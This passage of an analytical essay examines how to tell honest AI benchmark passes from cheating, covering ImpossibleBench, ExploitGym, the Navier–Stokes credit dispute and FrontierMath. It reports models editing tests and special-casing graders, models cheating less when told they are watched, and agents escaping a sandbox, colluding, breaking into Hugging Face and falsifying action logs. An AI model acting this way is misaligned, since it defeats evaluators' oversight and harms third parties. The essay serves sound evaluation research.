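Most of the earlier methods need an estimate of what an honest performer can do, which is hard to make for a new AI model. Impossible tasks don't require this estimate, because every honest performer has zero chance of passing. The Bayes factor against an honest pass is then infinite, so the base rate of cheating doesn't matter. GPT-5.2's successes on unfair SWE-bench problems were weaker evidence of cheating, because a good programmer may occasionally guess a name that the hidden tests require.

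### The task must really be impossible

Suppose a tester prepares 1,000 supposedly impossible tasks, but 50 have an honest solution that the tester overlooked. An honest model that solves 80 percent of those 50 would pass 40 tasks, and the tester would report a cheating rate of 4 percent when the true rate is zero. The same mistake matters much less for a model that passes 500 tasks, since at most 50 of those passes could be honest. A low pass rate therefore needs more careful checking than a high one before anyone treats it as proof of cheating.

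### How ImpossibleBench works

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) contains impossible versions of two coding benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified and LiveCodeBench (a collection of programming-contest problems). Its "one-off" tasks change the expected result of a single test, so that a prime-checking function might have to report that 7 is not prime. Its "conflicting" tasks add a test that contradicts an existing one, so that the same input might have to give both 4 and 5.

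The instructions were to follow the written description and leave the tests alone, but the models could still read and edit the tests and submit several times. Because the tests were visible, passing them was grader gaming rather than illicit information access.

On the one-off SWE-bench tasks, GPT-5 passed 76 percent, Claude Sonnet 3.7 passed 70 percent, Claude Opus 4.1 passed 54 percent and Claude Sonnet 4 passed 48 percent. On the conflicting tasks, GPT-5 passed 54 percent, Claude Opus 4.1 passed 50 percent and OpenAI's o3 passed 49 percent. These rates count only successful cheating, while AISI's count attempts.

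The Claude models mostly edited the tests, while OpenAI's models used a wider range of methods. When one test required a value to equal two different pieces of text, GPT-5 created an object that counts as equal to any text. Other solutions detected a particular test and returned the answer it required, or counted the test's calls and returned a different answer on the second.

Zhong and colleagues checked the SWE-bench tasks by running the altered tests on the developers' original fix and on the unchanged code, both of which should fail. They removed 8.8 percent of the one-off alterations and 3.4 percent of the conflicting ones because at least one of the two passed. This check would still miss an altered test that the developers' fix fails but another reasonable solution passes.

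*ImpossibleBench* could not run the check on LiveCodeBench, which has no standard solutions. GPT-5 passed only 3 of the 103 one-off tasks there (2.9 percent), so a few faulty tasks could account for the whole figure. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) found that 9 of 154 hard problems in the original LiveCodeBench either accept only one of several valid answers or include tests that break the problem's own rules. If a problem has several valid answers, an altered test might happen to require another of them, and a model could then pass it honestly.

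Errors in the altered tests can also make models look more honest than they are. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) left out 54 of 348 one-off and 66 of 348 conflicting SWE-bench tasks because the alteration had broken the test file, for example by stopping it from running. A model can't pass such a file by fitting its code to the tests unless it first repairs the file.

### What a pass says about the model

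A pass on a truly impossible task shows that the score is invalid, but the model may not have meant to deceive anyone. Gabor and colleagues object that many of the "cheats" in ImpossibleBench are corrections of a wrong test, which is arguably what a user would want. In one example, Claude Sonnet 3.7 restored an altered test to its correct form and left a comment explaining why. The model disobeyed an explicit instruction, but a programmer who read the comment would be unlikely to feel deceived.

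In another case, an altered test required Django to prefer an outdated setting to the new one. Claude Opus 4.1 wrote code that did so and said this kept Django compatible with older projects. Zhong and colleagues could not tell whether Claude had invented an excuse or misunderstood the task.

The objection has less force against the object that equals everything, which no user would want in their code.

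### Wording and access

Small changes to the instructions had large effects on some models:

| Change | Tasks | Model | Pass rate before | Pass rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strictest wording instead of the loosest | Conflicting LiveCodeBench | GPT-5 | over 85% | 1% |
| The same | Conflicting LiveCodeBench | o3 | over 85% | 33% |
| Strict wording instead of a looser one | Conflicting SWE-bench | GPT-5 | 66% | 54% |
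| The same | Conflicting SWE-bench | Claude Opus 4.1 | 55% | 50% |
| Option to stop and ask for a person | Conflicting SWE-bench | GPT-5 | 54% | 9% |
| The same | Conflicting SWE-bench | o3 | 49% | 12% |

The loosest instructions were to follow the description and pass all the tests. Doing both is impossible on these tasks, so a model that wrote code to fit the tests was following half of its instructions. But this ambiguity can't be the main reason for the high pass rates, because GPT-5 and o3 still passed more than 85 percent of the tasks when the instructions did not mention passing the tests. The strictest instructions were to stop and explain the problem if a test contradicted the description.

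Hiding the tests reduced passes to nearly zero, but it also lowered scores on the original, solvable tasks. Read-only access to the tests avoided most of that loss and stopped the edits, though not the other tricks. Allowing several submissions raised the average pass rate on conflicting SWE-bench tasks from 33 to 38 percent.

Wording still matters for newer models. Ghosh (2026), in *Truthgate*, tested three Claude models on the impossible LiveCodeBench tasks in November 2026. Sonnet 5.5 passed 39 of 180, or 21.7 percent, while Opus 5.5 passed 2.8 percent and Haiku 5.5 passed 1.7 percent. None of them passed a conflicting task. Ghosh then gave Sonnet the same 60 one-off tasks with one extra sentence in its instructions:

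| Extra sentence | Impossible tasks passed, out of 60 |
|---|---|
| None | 22 |
| An AI reviewer will read the transcript | 8 |
| A person will review the work | 6 |
| The session is being recorded | 6 |
| Do not write special cases for the tests | 1 |

Sonnet solved as many of the original tasks as before, so the extra sentences did not make it worse at programming.

Anthropic has its own set of impossible coding problems. *Section 4a*, an online summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model cheated on 37.5 percent of them, or 20.0 percent when told not to cheat. For Claude Opus 4.6, the rates were 45.0 and 37.5 percent, respectively.

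These rates are not good estimates of how often models cheat on ordinary tasks, where they can succeed honestly. Gabor and colleagues gave coding agents 145 hard but fair problems, along with most of the tests. OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5, wrote the expected answers into its code on 0.7 percent of them, and Anthropic's Claude Code did so on 2.1 percent. On nine other problems that were faulty, Codex did so on four and Claude Code on three. Nine problems are too few for a precise rate, but the difference suggests that a broken test can lead agents to cheat where a fair one would not.

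### ExploitGym's 898 vulnerabilities

ImpossibleBench's tasks were impossible on purpose. Another benchmark contained impossible tasks because its creators could not tell which ones had solutions.

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) collects 898 real security flaws: 520 in ordinary programs, 185 in Chrome's JavaScript engine, and 193 in the Linux kernel. Each task gives an agent one known flaw and an input that triggers it. The agent has to turn the flaw into an attack that runs code without permission, and prove that the attack works by retrieving a secret flag.

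Some flaws can only crash a program, so nobody could build the required attack from them. *Brief notes on the OpenAI/Hugging Face incident* quotes an estimate from the benchmark's creators that 60 to 70 percent of the tasks are solvable with the usual defences switched off. That would leave about 270 to 360 impossible tasks. But OpenAI reports only 198 tasks for which no model has ever produced a correct answer. Either the creators' estimate is too pessimistic, or models have produced correct answers to at least 70 tasks without using the given flaw.

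The second explanation is plausible because software often has more than one flaw. Wang and colleagues therefore counted an attempt as a success only if the agent captured the flag and an AI agent acting as judge found that the attempt used the given flaw.

| Model | Flags captured | Captured through the given flaw | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 226 | 157 | 69% |
| GPT-5.5 | 210 | 120 | 57% |
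| GPT-5.4 | 65 | 54 | 83% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 12 | 67% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36 | 15 | 42% |

By flags alone, Mythos Preview was 8 percent ahead of GPT-5.5. Counting only attacks through the given flaw, it was 31 percent ahead.

The judges were mostly accurate. Human reviewers labelled 58 of the attacks and rejected 28. Claude, the only judge for Mythos Preview's runs, wrongly accepted 2 of those 28. At that rate, about 5 of Mythos Preview's 157 successes would actually have used a different flaw, too few to change the comparison much.

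The other captures still took skill. Agents studying the given flaw often came across a more useful one nearby, and sometimes they decided the given flaw was useless and searched the program for another. Wang and colleagues consider finding other flaws an important ability in its own right, but they note that agents may already know about flaws in old software. An agent could therefore have captured a flag by remembering a flaw rather than discovering it.

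### The intrusion at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI ran ExploitGym on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable internal research model, and switched off some safeguards to measure their full ability. The agents left their isolated environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems to get information about the test. OpenAI (2026) said they were trying to get the test solutions, but METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the scoring worked. According to Axios' *Scoop*, Hugging Face said the solutions were the only customer data the agents had accessed.

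About 1,200 agents, which were supposed to work separately, had found a way to exchange messages, and METR estimates that about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had been given impossible tasks. According to OpenAI, 93 percent of the tasks they discussed came from the 198 that no model had ever solved, which make up 22 percent of the benchmark, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one.

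This doesn't show that impossibility itself led agents to cheat. Some of the 198 may just be very hard. OpenAI found that agents were more likely to join in the longer they worked, and a persistent agent will work for a long time on a very hard task as well as an impossible one.

### Invalid scores, real ability

Any scores the agents obtained through the intrusion would be worthless as a measure of the intended skill, which was turning a particular flaw into an attack. But the intrusion itself is evidence of some hacking skill, whereas receiving moves from an accomplice is no evidence of skill at chess.

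The agents exploited previously unknown flaws in real software and got into a company's live systems. OpenAI took this as evidence that its models' hacking abilities carry over to the real world, and Willison (2026) drew a similar conclusion in *OpenAI's accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*. This is reasonable, because a real break-in proves that the agents could do it, which a benchmark score cannot.

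It is harder to say how much ability the intrusion showed. *Brief notes on the OpenAI/Hugging Face incident* argues that it required no jump beyond the known abilities of the best models. Hundreds of agents shared their discoveries, and METR found that they reached some milestones that none could have reached alone. The intrusion is therefore better evidence of what a large group of agents can do than of what one agent can do on one task, which is what ExploitGym measures. It also doesn't provide a success rate.

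### Checking how the agent got the answer

A pass on an ImpossibleBench task is enough to show that the agent used improper means. The same inference doesn't work on ExploitGym, because nobody knows which of its tasks are impossible, and a stolen flag is identical to one captured by an honest attack. The evaluator therefore has to examine how the agent got the flag.

The incident shows why this matters. According to METR, the agents worked out within hours how to produce the correct flag for any of their tasks. They held back from simply submitting the flags because they assumed the scorer would also check how they had obtained them. METR understands that OpenAI's scorer did not check this, so the correct flags would probably have earned full marks.

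Even when the agents expected a check, they kept trying and looked for ways to falsify the records of their own actions. METR found small falsifications in roughly 7 percent of the transcripts it evaluated. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. The two findings may concern different records. To be safe, evaluators need a record of the agent's actions that the agent cannot change.

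Counting only the flags a model captures through the given flaw can also hide ability. Mythos Preview's main score excludes the 69 flags it captured by other routes, although someone defending a computer system would want to know about them. Wang and colleagues report both how often a model used the given flaw and how often it got in by any route.

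## Verified proofs of disputed origin: the Navier–Stokes result

OpenAI's agents learned to produce the correct flags on ExploitGym, but they got them in the wrong way. A benchmark score doesn't separate whether an answer is right from whether the system found it itself. Mathematical proofs raise the same problem. A computer can now check almost completely whether a proof is correct, but this doesn't show whether the system found the proof itself.

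The usual tool for formal verification is Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, people still have to confirm that the statement proved in Lean is the one they set out to prove. A mistake in one condition could turn a famous problem into a much easier one. Once they have confirmed this, the proof is correct whoever thought of it.

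### What OpenAI proved

On September 8, 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how a fluid moves. For a fluid that cannot be compressed, the main one is

$$\frac{\partial u}{\partial t} + (u\cdot\nabla)u = -\nabla p + \nu\,\Delta u + f$$

where u is the fluid's velocity, p its pressure, ν (nu) its viscosity, or internal friction, and f any outside force. The problem asks whether a smooth flow in three dimensions can "blow up", meaning that its speed grows without limit in a finite time.

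OpenAI's system proved that a fluid governed by the Navier–Stokes equations can blow up. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the fluid starts at rest and a smooth force acts on it. A vortex spirals inward, stretching and speeding up until it blows up, although its total energy stays finite.

The dispute is with two mathematicians, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, who worked with Buckmaster privately. They had proved blowup for the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity. The table shows who announced which result, including later ones that the mathematician Terence Tao listed in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

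| Equations | Blowup with a smooth outside force | Blowup with no outside force |
|---|---|---|
| Euler | Buckmaster and Alpöge, September 7 | OpenAI, September 8; Buckmaster, Alpöge and Matei Coiculescu, November 20 |
| Navier–Stokes | OpenAI, September 8 | Buckmaster and Alpöge, November 20 |

OpenAI says that on September 1 it set groups of AI agents to work on all the open Millennium problems and some easier ones. Nearly 100 agents solved the unforced Euler problem in about 50 hours. OpenAI then moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution. The successful group had about 10,000 agents and finished about 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write the proof in Lean and check it. OpenAI put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy*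 (2026).

The system's operators chose the problems, told some groups to look for a proof of smoothness and others for a counterexample, and used OpenAI's coding tool Codex to gather the most useful ideas from each group and pass them on. Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's mathematics team, says nobody on the team knew enough about fluid dynamics to contribute to the mathematics, TNW reports in *OpenAI’s Bubeck denies trying to cut Anthropic mathematician from credit*. If he is right, the system did the mathematics, but its operators made some valuable decisions about where to look.

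### The method both teams used

Both teams relied on a strategy that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, two mathematicians in Spain, had already published. Tao (2026), in *Finite time blowup with smooth forcing term for the incompressible porous medium*, explains it by writing the equations as N(u) = f, where N covers everything except the outside force. Suppose a smooth flow u<sub>lo</sub> solves the equations with some smooth force. Adding a small, fine-grained correction u<sub>hi</sub> to the flow requires an extra force of

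$$f_{hi} = N(u_{lo}+u_{hi}) - N(u_{lo}).$$

The trick is to choose a correction that changes the flow noticeably but needs hardly any extra force. Repeating this with ever finer corrections can make the flow blow up in the limit. But the extra forces may add up to a rough total, which the Millennium problem does not allow. Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had not overcome this difficulty for the Euler equations. According to Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, Buckmaster and Alpöge did so on August 15, after almost a year of work with Claude and Codex. They had a Lean-checked proof by August 22.

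### The two accounts

Buckmaster says OpenAI took up this approach after hearing about his and Alpöge's unpublished work. On September 6, OpenAI told him it had a Navier–Stokes proof. Live Science reports that OpenAI's use of the word "forced" was "a bright red flag" to him because he knew of almost nobody else working that way. He and Alpöge had been putting all their drafts into Codex. He asked whether the new model had used those sessions, and OpenAI told him it did not look up user data. He says he asked again about training and got no answer. He wrote that he did not know whether OpenAI had used their data and was "not accusing anyone of anything".

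OpenAI agrees that a rumour prompted its effort. It says it heard that somebody had solved two Millennium problems, and realised only later that the rumour concerned Buckmaster and Alpöge. It denies that its researchers or agents saw any of the pair's work before publication. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, added that nobody had looked at the pair's prompts and that the agents had no live web access, though OpenAI says the agents could read a stored copy of the internet.

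OpenAI's position on training became firmer within a day. On September 8 it wrote that, "while unlikely", it could not rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models. The next evening it told the New York Times that Buckmaster's Codex prompts from the previous two months could not possibly have influenced the system, even through training. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize* includes the later statement.

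The second statement covers the August 15 breakthrough, so if true, it removes most of the suspicion. But it covers only Buckmaster's prompts and leaves out most of the year the pair spent working towards the breakthrough. It also doesn't explain why OpenAI could suddenly rule out something it had previously called only unlikely.

The two sides also disagree about two matters that don't bear on where the proof came from. One is whether Bubeck tried to remove Alpöge as an author, which Bubeck denies. The other is whether Bubeck threatened Buckmaster's career. He has apologised for the remark that led to that accusation.

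### How much could have leaked

Nobody had a complete Navier–Stokes solution for OpenAI's model to copy, whereas a model could copy a complete fix on SWE-bench. Buckmaster and Alpöge had only an unverified proof for a somewhat easier version. Even if OpenAI's model had learned everything in their drafts, it would still have had to find the last step. That step might have been short, since Tao thought before OpenAI's announcement that Buckmaster and Alpöge's method would probably extend to Navier–Stokes.

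The rumour certainly affected OpenAI's decision to spend so much computing power on the Millennium problems, but OpenAI probably learned little from it about how to solve them. According to eChai Ventures' *The Navier-Stokes Week*, Elliot Glazer, a mathematician at Epoch AI, tried to trace the rumour and heard that in its original version Claude had proved Navier–Stokes "true". Presumably this meant that flows always stay smooth, which is the opposite of what OpenAI's agents went on to prove. The version Glazer heard would therefore have sent researchers in the wrong direction, although more accurate information may also have reached OpenAI, as Buckmaster suspects.

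The use of an outside force is weaker evidence of copying than Buckmaster's term "red flag" implies. The official problem allows a smooth force in a counterexample, and being able to choose the force makes a counterexample easier to build, so a system searching hard for any valid counterexample might well use a force. If an independent effort would use one half the time and an effort guided by the drafts would always use one, the Bayes factor in favour of guidance would be only 2.

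The details of the proofs could be stronger evidence, but the early comparisons conflict. OpenAI says the proofs differ significantly. According to Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*, OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof followed a method similar to the pair's, while Bubeck said its Euler proof used totally different means. Two proofs can share a strategy but differ in almost every detail, and both teams could have taken the strategy from Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa.

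Alpöge's first impression was that OpenAI's proof looked more like another Euler proof that he and Buckmaster had not published. If he is right, comparing the published papers would miss the most important resemblance. But he said this soon after he began reading, and he is a party to the dispute.

The unforced Euler result is good evidence that OpenAI's system had real ability. The system proved something that Buckmaster and Alpöge had not announced, and leaving out the force makes the problem harder. But this result does not rule out that the system had help with Navier–Stokes.

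Buckmaster and Alpöge's later proofs do not settle the matter either, because they show what the pair could do with AI by November, not what information OpenAI's model had in September. Scientific American had noted that many experts think of the Millennium problem as having no outside force, and that it was unclear whether the forcing method could be extended to that case. The November proof handled that case with a different method. The pair, again using AI heavily, computed an approximate solution that repeats itself at ever smaller scales, then proved that an exact solution lies nearby.

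On the public evidence, the rumour influenced OpenAI's choice of problem. Storing the drafts with OpenAI made it possible for its model to learn from them, but there is no direct public evidence that it did.

### Records that could settle it

TNW suggests finding out which OpenAI products and plans the pair used, whether OpenAI could train on their data, and what the agents' logs contain.

| Record | Who should have it | What it could show |
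|---|---|---|
| Dated drafts and Codex sessions, including unpublished proofs | Buckmaster and Alpöge; OpenAI | Which ideas the pair had, and when |
| Account plans and data settings | The same | Whether OpenAI's rules allowed training on the sessions |
| Sources and dates of all training data | OpenAI | Whether the sessions, or text derived from them, reached the model |
| Prompts and agent logs | OpenAI | When the main ideas first appeared, and what led to them |
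| Staff messages from August 15 onwards | OpenAI | Who knew about the work, and whether they knew the method |

The training records would have to cover several versions of the model. OpenAI says it had been training the model since August 28, and it switched the agents to a further-trained version during the run. The August date means that the drafts existed in time to be included in the training data. Buckmaster read the date as an admission that OpenAI had trained on data from after his breakthrough, but a company can start training in late August on data it collected in June.

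The agents working on Navier–Stokes sent 2.7 million messages. If the logs show that the agents tried rough forces, failed, and gradually found a way to smooth them, that would favour independent discovery. A finished idea with no earlier attempts would be more suspicious, but it would not prove copying, since a strong model may work out a good deal before it writes anything down, and its training data included a lot of legitimate mathematics.

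The drafts may also contain an accidental canary string. Alpöge says he and Buckmaster made puns on the names used in their unpublished proof, such as "smooth criminale". That pun is now public, but if the model could complete other names that appear only in the private drafts, it would almost certainly have trained on those drafts. Failing to complete them would be only weak evidence that it had not.

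OpenAI could also rerun the agents on a version of the model trained without any of the pair's data. If they found the proof again, the drafts were unnecessary. If they failed, the result would be harder to interpret, because that version might be weaker for other reasons. Repeating the full run would cost millions of dollars, but OpenAI could start by testing only whether the agents can find a way to keep the force smooth.

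### When the earlier work is public

The origin of a result is much easier to judge when anyone can read the possible sources. eChai Ventures recounts that in August 2026 three mathematicians objected to how OpenAI had presented ten results from its Astra model. One of them, Stephen Miller of Yeshiva University, said that a result on sphere packing, the study of how densely equal spheres can fill space, relied on his own 2016 paper. OpenAI said it would make updates "consistent with standard academic practice". Other mathematicians can judge Miller's complaint without OpenAI's logs by comparing the result with his paper. Crediting a source poorly is a different fault from illicit information access, because anyone may use a published theorem, but it still misleads readers about how much the system found itself.

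The year before, OpenAI had mistaken published solutions for new ones. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, an OpenAI vice president, announced in a post that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten previously unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that lists these problems, called this a dramatic misrepresentation. He had marked the problems "open" because he did not know of a solution, and GPT-5 had found solutions in existing papers. Weil deleted the post.

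The solutions were right, and finding them in obscure papers is a useful skill, but Weil's post implied a different one. Bloom could settle the matter quickly because the papers were published years before GPT-5 existed.

### FrontierMath

The owner of a benchmark can hold back some questions to test a model again later, but a single discovery can't be checked this way. This became important for FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems that Epoch AI introduced in November 2024. The best models at the time solved fewer than 2 percent of them. On December 20, OpenAI announced that its model o3 had solved 25.2 percent.

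Epoch AI acknowledged OpenAI's support for the benchmark that same day, and the arrangement became controversial in January 2025. OpenAI had paid for the problems and had access to most of them and their solutions. Some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known this. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI said its contract had prevented earlier disclosure, and admitted that it should have negotiated harder for the right to tell the mathematicians. He also said OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on the problems.

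Outsiders could not check whether OpenAI kept that agreement. The agreement also would not necessarily stop a developer from using the problems to choose between versions of a model. Glazer thought the o3 score was legitimate, but said Epoch AI could not vouch for the score until it had run its own test. Epoch AI was then preparing a held-out set of about 50 problems whose solutions OpenAI would not receive.

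In April 2025 Epoch AI tested the public version of o3 on the wider benchmark, and it solved only about 10 percent of the problems. The drop is poor evidence of cheating, because OpenAI had tested a different version of o3 on a different selection of problems, probably with more computing power.

A later comparison used problems that OpenAI had seen and problems that Epoch AI had held back. In January 2026 Epoch AI reported these results for GPT-5.2 Pro on the hardest part of FrontierMath:

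| Problems | Solved | Share |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI had the solutions | 5 of 28 | 18% |
| Epoch AI held them back | 10 of 20 | 50% |

If the model had memorised the solutions it could have seen, it should have done better on the first group, but it did much worse. If the two groups were equally hard for the model, it would do this much better on the held-out problems only about 2 percent of the time, so those problems were probably easier. That could hide a small benefit from access, but a large one is unlikely because the model solved only 5 of the 28 problems. This isn't direct evidence about o3's 25.2 percent, which came from an earlier model that Epoch AI never tested on the held-out set.
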